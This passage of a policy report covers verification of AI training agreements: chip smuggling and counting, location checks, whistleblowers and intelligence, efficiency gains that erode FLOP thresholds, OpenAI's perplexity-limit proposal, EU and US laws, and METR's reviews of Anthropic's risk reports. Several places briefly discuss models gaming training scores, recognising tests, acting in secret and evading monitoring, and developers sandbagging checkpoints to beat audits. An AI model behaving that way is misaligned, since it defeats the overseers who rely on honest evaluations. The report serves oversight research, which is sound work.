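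According to reporting that Epoch cites, Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would provide about as much computing power as 111,000 H100s. The discrepancy raised the alarm, but the counts alone don't identify who has the chips. The evidence doesn't show that all of them reached China, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none did.

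Trade records are another check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that they are consistent with smugglers having moved more than $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia. Wasil and colleagues had proposed using customs data this way two years earlier.

Smuggling is an imperfect guide to how well a treaty would work. Existing controls do not require every owner to register its chips, and selling restricted chips is legal inside China. A treaty that China had signed could require registration, ban those sales and let inspectors look for the chips there. But smugglers mostly supply many separate buyers, while a government could gather the chips for one project and use its intelligence services to help hide them.

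Nvidia's sales records would also miss chips made in China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least in rated speed. A verifier that tries to account for 98.5% of the world's chips cannot ignore a producer of this size, so an agreement would also need inspectors at Chinese factories.

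### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Chips whose location can be verified would make it easier to keep the count up to date. In a typical design, a trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. This is often enough to rule out a particular country, but it doesn't show what the chip is computing. A disconnected chip cannot reply, so the rules would have to treat a long silence as a reason to inspect.

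The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require checks on exported AI chips, though not necessarily this check. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would let the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including location signals and periodic audits, and give it up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so owners might have time to move chips before the auditors arrive.

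The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Nvidia's representatives told Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said the representatives never put this in writing.

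According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), pressure for the bill increased in November after Nvidia's chief executive admitted an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defense package, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but Congress still had to pass the package. Nvidia had meanwhile announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in AI to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for American government audits.

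Even if it becomes law, the act would provide only part of the accounting that a treaty needs. It would cover chips that companies export or transfer abroad, but not chips that stay in the United States. The wording Rehman quotes also appears to exclude chips that are already abroad and do not move. The information would go to the American government, and China would have little reason to accept that government's word about the chips in either country.

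### Six layers, three of them human

Baker and colleagues drew on existing research and 18 expert interviews to identify six layers of verification. They consider the layers largely independent, and think each could verify compliance on its own if states fully implemented it.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their work for confidential analysis | Unsolved security problems, including suppliers that states do not trust |
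| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power and other readings show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
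| Personnel interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted communications | Adversarial, and hard for other states to check |

Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence can help with all four subgoals, including the search for hidden chips. They need no new technology, so states could use them soonest. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information as less robust supplements to the six layers.

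Readiness matters because the technical layers of verification are late. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), December 2026), a nonspecialist's review, concludes that an agreement to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. With the declared data centers closed, hidden chips would be the main remaining danger, and people would provide much of the evidence about them.

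If each person who knows about a violation independently reports it with probability q, the formula for random checks also gives the chance of at least one report. With q = 1%, a project known to 200 people would have an 87% chance of being reported, but one known to 20 people would have only an 18% chance. Nobody has a reliable estimate of q for a secret AI project. People's decisions to report are also unlikely to be independent, because a government would choose loyal staff and could threaten all of them at once. As AI does more of the research, a secret project may also need fewer people.

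Rewards and protection for informants could raise q. Wasil and colleagues cite an American program that pays people who report securities fraud 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million, a fifth of the $415 million settlement.

A bill that the US Senate has passed and sent to the House of Representatives would apply the same percentages to chip smuggling. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, it would also forbid employers to retaliate against whistleblowers and require an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The program could help American officials find diverted chips, but an engineer at a secret Chinese site would need a safe way to make contact and probably a way out of the country.

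Regular interviews deal with part of this problem. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors meet employees in person, because a government could block other contact. Interviewing everyone privately would also make it harder for officials to tell who had talked. But inspectors can interview only the people they know about, and a government could leave a secret project's staff off the list or coach them. Baker and colleagues say better lie detection might help but warn that governments could abuse it.

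Intelligence agencies can look for hidden computing power without permission, by intercepting messages, recruiting informants and combining what they learn with customs and banking records. Wasil and colleagues propose that banks report unusual purchases of AI hardware, though shell companies could disguise the buyer. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI computing.

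However, secret evidence is awkward to use in an agreement. An agency that publishes its proof may expose an informant, but if it withholds the proof, other governments have to trust its word. An intelligence lead is therefore most useful if the agreement lets inspectors follow it up with a visit.

Nobody can reliably quantify these three layers, so a verifier shouldn't enter an assumed 80% or 90% into the deterrence formula. But the layers do make a secret project riskier, especially one that needs many chips, construction workers and engineers. And although a cheater could practice against a copy of a technical monitor, it cannot test in advance whether a colleague will talk.

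### How long chip accounting could work

Chip accounting relies on two assumptions, that large training runs need specialized chips and that many of those chips must be close together. Training across distant sites weakens the second assumption, because each site can be small enough to escape notice. Astral Codex Ten reports that the largest successful decentralized run has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of frontier models. That run still used specialized AI chips, so a complete chip count would have included them.

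Training on ordinary phones and computers would be a more serious problem because nobody tracks them, but their slow connections and limited memory make them poorly suited to the work. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. A government could hardly enlist that many in secret.

The risk would increase if production of consumer devices grew quickly. Plan A suggests that once the world was on course for about twice today's production, governments might have to limit sales or redesign consumer chips so that the chips could not train AI. Astral Codex Ten expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s at the current growth rate, or sooner if AI causes an economic boom.

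Faster AI chips make accounting harder in another way, because a cheater needs to hide fewer of them. About 4,400 of the chips that trained Beam match 10,000 H100s, based on the peak speed that Reflection gives. A verifier should therefore count computing power as well as chips, and give priority to tracing the newest chip models. Better training methods have a similar effect. If they halve the FLOP needed to train a dangerous model, a verifier can tolerate only half as many hidden chips.

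Plan A assumes that untrackable computing will take about ten years to become feasible, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*. Whether that is realistic depends largely on how quickly decentralized training grows. The largest decentralized runs are about 1,000 times smaller than frontier runs. They would catch up in ten years if their size relative to the frontier doubled every year, or in five if it quadrupled.

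## Whether counting training compute still measures what matters

Governments care about what a model can do, but they limit training compute because it is easier to measure. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less compute, a verifier can count every chip and FLOP correctly and still miss a dangerous model trained below the limit.

Compute became the usual measure for good reasons. As *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains, for several years developers improved their models mainly by pre-training on a larger scale, which took scarce chips and energy that regulators could track. Regulators could also roughly predict a model's performance from the size of its training run, using formulas called scaling laws.

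### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

The relationship between training compute and capability has weakened. Anthropic's chief science officer revealed on December 4 that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 FLOP, and many with considerably fewer (Kaplan 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Some of these models advanced the frontier.

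The forum user backslashN (2026) says in *backslashN's Shortform* that the totals include reinforcement learning. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" allows exceptions and guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10^26 FLOP. A threshold at that level might therefore still catch the strongest models.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, thinks a threshold based only on training compute would miss too many cases. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, he said that relying on 10^26 FLOP alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside regulation. McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better training methods, not just more compute. He says outsiders have generally overestimated Anthropic's compute, and he believes the company trains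 more efficiently than its competitors. Most competitors keep their compute totals secret, so outsiders can't tell how closely compute corresponds to capability across the industry.

### The same capability for fewer FLOP

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer needs only about a sixth as much compute to match a model from a year earlier. This is higher than previous estimates but broadly consistent with them. Old and new models often have no tests in common, because a test stops being useful once models get nearly everything right, so the paper uses overlapping results to put all the models and tests on one scale.

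At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would after two years need

10^26 ÷ 6² = 10^26 ÷ 36 ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is slightly less than Reflection used to pre-train Beam. The table applies the same rate to two hidden clusters from earlier examples, with chips running at 40% of peak speed.

| When the run starts | FLOP needed | Time on 10,000 H100s | Time on 3,300 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
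| Today | 10^26 | 289 days | 29 months |
| In one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 48 days | 4.8 months |
| In two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 8 days | 24 days |

After one year of progress, the larger cluster could finish before anyone reacted if analysis and a government response take 90 days, as in the earlier example. The smaller cluster has only a hundredth of the computing power that Plan A would leave untracked. Plan A would also make new training methods public, on the reasoning that governments would be monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. BackslashN worries that Anthropic's figures undermine that reasoning.

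The sixfold rate describes past progress and may not continue. After two years, reaching the capability would take about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP with threefold annual gains, or 10^24 with tenfold gains.

A small project may also benefit less than average, because some methods work well only in large runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a technique makes a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. If much recent progress comes from such methods, a cheater with few chips would fall behind the schedule in the table.

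### Capability from outside the counted run

Even an accurate total depends on what the rules count as part of the run. A rule that counted only pre-training would have missed most of the work that went into Beam. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 gained dramatic improvements in reasoning from reinforcement learning on existing pre-trained models. A developer can apply reinforcement learning to an old checkpoint months later, so the count has to carry over from one stage to the next. Otherwise, a developer could split a large run into several small ones.

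Using more computation at inference can make a model more capable without further training. Reasoning models can do this by working through hard questions at greater length. With early reasoning models, 100 times as much computation per question typically raised scores on a mathematics competition from about 20% to about 80%. A cap on training compute would not restrict inference, and Daley cites these gains as one reason training compute cannot serve as a permanent proxy for capability.

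Developers can also use distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. The new model benefits from the compute used to train the other model, but its own total doesn't include it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. Distillation accounts for only part of that difference, because Chinese developers also benefit from published research, stolen secrets and efficiency methods that American companies have already proved. The estimate therefore doesn't show how much compute distillation saves, but it suggests that a follower's FLOP total can be a poor guide to its model's capability.

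### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki instead called for common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. Suppose the text has N tokens, and the model gives the correct tokens probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N. Then

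log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

If a model gives the two tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity on that text is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers also call log-perplexity "loss", and a lower loss means better predictions.

On OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI began to get groundbreaking results in mathematics when it upgraded to a model at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

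The main advantage of a perplexity limit over a FLOP limit is that perplexity reflects improvements in pre-training methods. If a developer finds a way to pre-train an equally good model with a sixth of the compute, the FLOP total falls but the perplexity stays the same.

Loss can also change quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzed OpenAI's data for the evaluation group METR and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate but less than five months at the later one, so a verifier would need to measure new models often.

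Extrapolating far from so few months of data would be unwise. The forum user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the fast decline could be a temporary catch-up. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automated research. The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, because OpenAI used only a small amount of text.

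### What a verifier would need to check perplexity

Developers measure loss on different texts and divide text into tokens differently. If one model's tokens are twice as long as another's, its loss per token can be twice as high even when both predict the text equally well. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published loss curves, but according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), only the shapes are comparable. A verifier would need a shared test text and a common unit, such as loss per character.

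Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared dataset, but that preventing manipulation would be harder. Developers want their models to do well on ordinary tests, but a perplexity limit gives them a reason to make their models look worse. The paper's simplest example is a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but because it gives Z zero probability, its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that letter.

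An auditor would spot that trick at once, but subtler ones might work. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and datasets, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the developer has hidden. Some cases would still be ambiguous, because a developer might have good reasons to change how its model divides text or to train it to predict several tokens at once.

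The verifier would also have to know that it was testing the right checkpoint, because the developer could submit a weak base model while continuing to train a stronger one. Commitments and sampled re-execution could tie the tested checkpoint to the declared run, and a zero-knowledge proof like the one in *zkLLMPoT* could confirm the checkpoint's loss without revealing the weights. That proof would not show whether the developer had deliberately made the checkpoint predict badly.

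### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan welcomes shared measures and considers loss an excellent research tool, but objects to basing a limit on it. The first problem is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing the base model's loss. The figures below come from Kaplan's analysis, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability scores are from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many tests.

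| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130 and 140.

Kaplan also expects developers to game the measure once they have a reason to. The third objection is that a limit on pre-training alone would push them toward more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed task can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what its developer intended. Anthropic's automated tests partly support this concern. Misalignment scores fell as the underlying pre-trained models grew, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But newer models are also better at recognizing tests,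 which makes the comparison less reliable.

Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pre-training and proposed using it alongside other measurements, so the objections apply most strongly to a limit on perplexity alone. Larsen and colleagues would support even that limit as a first step if a reasonable third party judged compliance. But they think existing pre-trained models may already be good enough for further reinforcement learning to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems despite the limit.

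Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies would keep discovering better methods while the limit was in force. A company that later broke the limit, or was freed by its relaxation, could use all those methods at once and catch up quickly. Rivals could also steal the methods in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues therefore want restrictions on research into pre-training methods too, though these would be harder to verify than a test score.

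### Compute as an early warning

Daley defends compute limits because a large training run can produce evidence before the developer finishes or deploys the model. A verifier can notice the chips and power for the run even before training begins, whereas perplexity and capability tests require a model to test. Daley treats compute as a warning indicator and expects verifiers to monitor different things as the technology changes.

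Compute also remains valuable to the developers with the best methods. Nesov, a forum user, guesses that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods introduced in 2026 make training about three times as efficient. If so, matching the model with those methods would still take about 10^26 FLOP, and surpassing it would take more. Large runs can continue to matter while a fixed threshold becomes less useful, because developers can use better methods to train the same model with less compute or to get a better model from the same chips.

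The early warning is therefore more reliable for models at the frontier than for models that match what the frontier could do a year or two ago. That may be enough for an agreement meant to avoid surprise advances, but an agreement meant to prevent anyone from acquiring a particular dangerous capability would need a threshold that fell over time.

### Revising the threshold

Anthropic used to describe 10^26 FLOP as a starting point for regulation, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. At sixfold gains a year, that tenfold reduction makes up for only about 15 months of progress. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework Anthropic published that month would apply to developers that train models above 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The financial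 conditions spare small companies but would be of little use in a treaty, because a secret government project would have no revenue to report and could hide its spending.

The framework also calls for a review at least once a year. Even if reviews happen on time, a threshold that was right in January would be about six times too high by December. Negotiators could start with a lower threshold, or avoid yearly renegotiation by writing an automatic reduction into the agreement. But an automatic schedule could lower the threshold too quickly or too slowly, because nobody can predict efficiency gains accurately.

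By Shavit's estimates, a threshold 50 times lower would also require about 50 times as many chip inspections for an owner of 100,000 H100s. It would cover many more lawful runs, too. If the threshold kept falling, the cost of inspection or the burden on ordinary research would eventually become unacceptable.

Anthropic therefore wants to move eventually from compute thresholds to capability thresholds. According to IT之家, Kaplan's suggestions include testing models once all their training is complete, measuring how well they evade monitoring, and tracking how much AI speeds up research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies, and developers would wait before using a new model internally to build its successor.

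Capability tests can miss abilities that nobody thought to look for, and they give warning later than compute measurements do. A sensible compromise is to use a fairly low compute threshold to decide which runs must be declared, and test results to decide which of those may continue. Inspectors could then concentrate their most expensive checks on the runs with the most worrying results.

### Checking data and checkpoints as well as totals

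These trends reduce the value of measuring FLOP precisely. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, it improves by 30% in less than two months, so eliminating the 30% margin of error in the European Union's guidelines would do little to keep dangerous models below a threshold. A verifier would usually learn more by finding out which model a run started from and what happened to that model afterwards.

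Verifiers should therefore test checkpoints throughout reinforcement learning as well as at the end of pre-training. A verifier that looked only at base models would have seen almost no difference between GPT-4o and o3. An agreement should specify which reinforcement learning checkpoints developers must keep. The tests should also allow the model as much computation per question as its users could afford, since a short time limit could understate the model's abilities.

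Data checks matter more because the main evidence of distillation is in the training data. The verifier needs to know which examples another model generated, which model it was, and whether that model came from a declared run. Otherwise a developer could train a large teacher in secret and declare only the small student. Recording the source of each dataset would help, but a developer could still label generated text as human writing. Re-execution would reproduce the training without revealing the false label.

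The verifier may also have to examine the training code to judge whether a low FLOP total reflects a weak model or an unusually efficient method. Keeping this check confidential protects more than commercial interests, because a careless inspection could leak code that would help others, including hidden projects, train equally capable models with fewer chips.

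## What laws and audits verify today

Laws in Europe and the United States use FLOP thresholds to determine which developers have special duties, but developers calculate their own totals and no authority measures them. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* attributes this reliance on self-reporting to the lack of any technical means of verifying training. Regulators and auditors today can mostly check paperwork, finished models and, in a few cases, a company's internal data.

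### How the European Union counts compute

The European Union's AI Act has two compute thresholds, as the law firm WilmerHale explains in *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Above 10^23 FLOP, the law presumes a model that can generate text, images or video is general-purpose, and its developer must document it. Above 10^25 FLOP, it presumes the model carries "systemic risk", and the developer must also continuously assess and reduce that risk.

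The European Commission (2025) explains how to count training compute in an annex to its guidelines. According to PPC Land, developers must include all computing that directly contributes to updating the weights, which covers pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

Beam shows how much the definition can matter. Its pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the higher threshold. Reinforcement learning then used 294,000 chip-days, against 135,000 for pre-training. If the chips had worked at the same average rate in both stages, the total for the two would be

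3.3 × 10^24 × (1 + 294 ÷ 135) ≈ 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP

That is just over the threshold, but the true figure is probably lower, because chips that generate text often run further below their peak speed. To determine whether Beam crossed the threshold, a regulator would need Reflection's logs from the later stage and would have to agree with Reflection on how to count the millions of attempts the model produced.

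With the 30% margin of error, a reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP could be an acceptable estimate for a run as large as 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP. WilmerHale adds that developers must keep records of how they made the estimate, so an official could at least repeat the arithmetic.

A separate rule covers companies that modify someone else's model. According to the law firm Freshfields, such a company takes on a developer's duties if its changes use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The rule spares the regulator from handling small modifications, but two companies could each add 30% in turn and stay under the limit, even though their combined changes exceed it.

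Under the EU AI Act, developers must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed crosses that threshold in about three days, and two weeks after that it would have done almost 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52, the two weeks start earlier if the developer knows that the model will cross the threshold, so a developer planning a large run should give notice before the run starts. The Commission relies on developers to report when they knew a model would cross the threshold.

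### What the Commission can demand

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It usually starts by requesting documents. *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), as reproduced by the legal site Springlex, allows the Commission to request the documentation the act requires and any other information it needs to judge compliance. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first. A scientific panel that advises the Commission can also prompt a request.

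The Commission can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a warning from the scientific panel, according to the text of Article 92 on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The European Commission's *Article 92* page confirms that this power survived the act's 2026 amendments. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API (the connection that lets outside software use it) or other technical means, including access to source code.

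Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the request for information as the foundation of enforcement, because without it the AI Office cannot know how a developer trained its model. Developers can face fines for giving incomplete or misleading answers or for refusing access. Article 101 of the act caps these fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

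These are the strongest inspection powers in any of the laws discussed here, and a dishonest developer would have to lie to an authority that can ask follow-up questions. Someone who reads the code and the chip records could check whether the hardware and architecture estimates of a run's size roughly agree, as they should, but all of this evidence would come from the developer. API access lets experts test what a model can do, but not check how many FLOP or which documents went into it. Articles 91 and 92 also do not require developers to save intermediate checkpoints or commit to their records in advance, so the most useful evidence may be gone by the time the authority requests it.

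MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reports that draft procedural rules would spell out the European Commission's access to source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure. Access to infrastructure would matter most for verification, because an inspector inside the data center could compare the declared run with the machines that supposedly carried it out.

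Developers can also show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which PPC Land notes may reduce the scrutiny they face. This saves effort for both sides, but the Commission may end up examining signatories' figures the least.

### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

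New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and developers can already register. The trade news site The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

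| Law | Who has the main duties | In force | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | The Commission can demand records and evaluate models |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP with revenue above $500 million | January 2026 | No audit required |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | January 2027 | No audit required |
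| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | January 2027 | Annual independent audit from 2028 |

The state laws are mainly about catastrophic harm. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), says that some frontier AI laws set the threshold at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A training run that broke a limit but harmed nobody would not lead to an incident report. SB 53 does not require a developer to publish a run's FLOP total, list its datasets or keep its checkpoints. The law's 10^26 FLOP threshold only determines whether it applies, and according to Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less compute than that.

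The fines are also small for companies of this size: $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with more than $500 million. In the earlier inspection game where the offender keeps the proceeds, a fine deters only if the gain is less than the fine multiplied by the chance of detection. With a 50% chance, $1 million would deter violations worth less than $500,000. The maximum European fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million, which would deter violations worth less than €300 million at the same odds. Bad publicity, lawsuits and repeated violations would increase the penalty in both places, so the American laws may deter more than the fines alone would.

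### Which claims rest on the developer's word

An outsider who wanted to confirm the basic facts of a training run under these laws would find the following evidence.

| Claim | Main evidence today | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| The run used the stated number of FLOP | The developer's estimate | The Commission can request the records behind it |
| The developer used the stated data and nothing else | The developer's documentation, and a public summary in the EU | The Commission can ask for details, but no law requires anyone to repeat the training |
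| This checkpoint came from the declared run | The developer's statement | The Commission can test the model, which does not establish its origin |
| The model meets the developer's safety standard | The developer's tests and risk reports | The Commission can test it; outside reviewers can when the developer invites them; Illinois auditors will review large developers from 2028 |
| The developer made no undeclared large run | The lack of a notification | Employees can report one |

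The first three claims rest on self-reporting everywhere, although in Europe a false answer to an official request can be punished. The third claim is the weakest of these. All four laws start from what a developer declares, so they deal mostly with subgoals 1.A and 1.B in Baker and colleagues' scheme. They help with undeclared work mainly by protecting whistleblowers. Outsiders have made more progress on the fourth claim, about safety, and the best-documented case is Anthropic.

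### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight claims to make its case on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act in secret. The nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed the case in October.

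METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one, so they could judge the argument but could not compare it with training logs. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, but made no redactions. METR changed some wording after Anthropic's comments but none of its conclusions.

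METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

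The doubt about detection limits how much the verdict can reassure anyone. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that the method reports "low risk" 95% of the time when the risk really is low but also 50% of the time when it is high. After a report of low risk, the chance that the risk is high falls only to

(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 5.5%

These numbers are invented, but they show why a reviewer can agree with a conclusion and still find the evidence for it weak.

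METR's access has varied widely over time. In March 2026 it saw an unredacted risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). Its pilot study of the danger of rogue AI agents, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

The most detailed review took place in the autumn, when four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up its research. They saw measurements of pre-training and reinforcement learning, training compute by area, test results for internal models and forecasts for future ones, and they interviewed staff. This information includes much of what a verifier of training would want to see, although METR used it for a different purpose.

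Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material, but it acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal.

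The access led to a disagreement with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. This disagreement is evidence that METR's review was independent.

Critics still question METR's independence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that the companies decide how much access evaluators get. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access similar to an employee's, but no law requires it to keep doing so. During the autumn project, Anthropic offered a job to one of METR's co-authors, who declined. METR would now require anyone in that position to withdraw. METR takes no money from AI companies, and at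 the time none of its employees held shares in Anthropic, though some have close friends at AI companies.

OpenAI's own report on the same subject, published later that month, contained richer data than METR's, according to Mother Jones. Readers could therefore examine more of the evidence in OpenAI's account of itself than in METR's independent assessment of a rival. However, OpenAI chose what to include, and readers cannot know what it left out.

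### The four AI Assurance Levels

Outside checks such as a review of one document and an 11-week visit do not deserve the same trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit can support. The levels rise as auditors rely less on what the company tells them and look at more of the organization.

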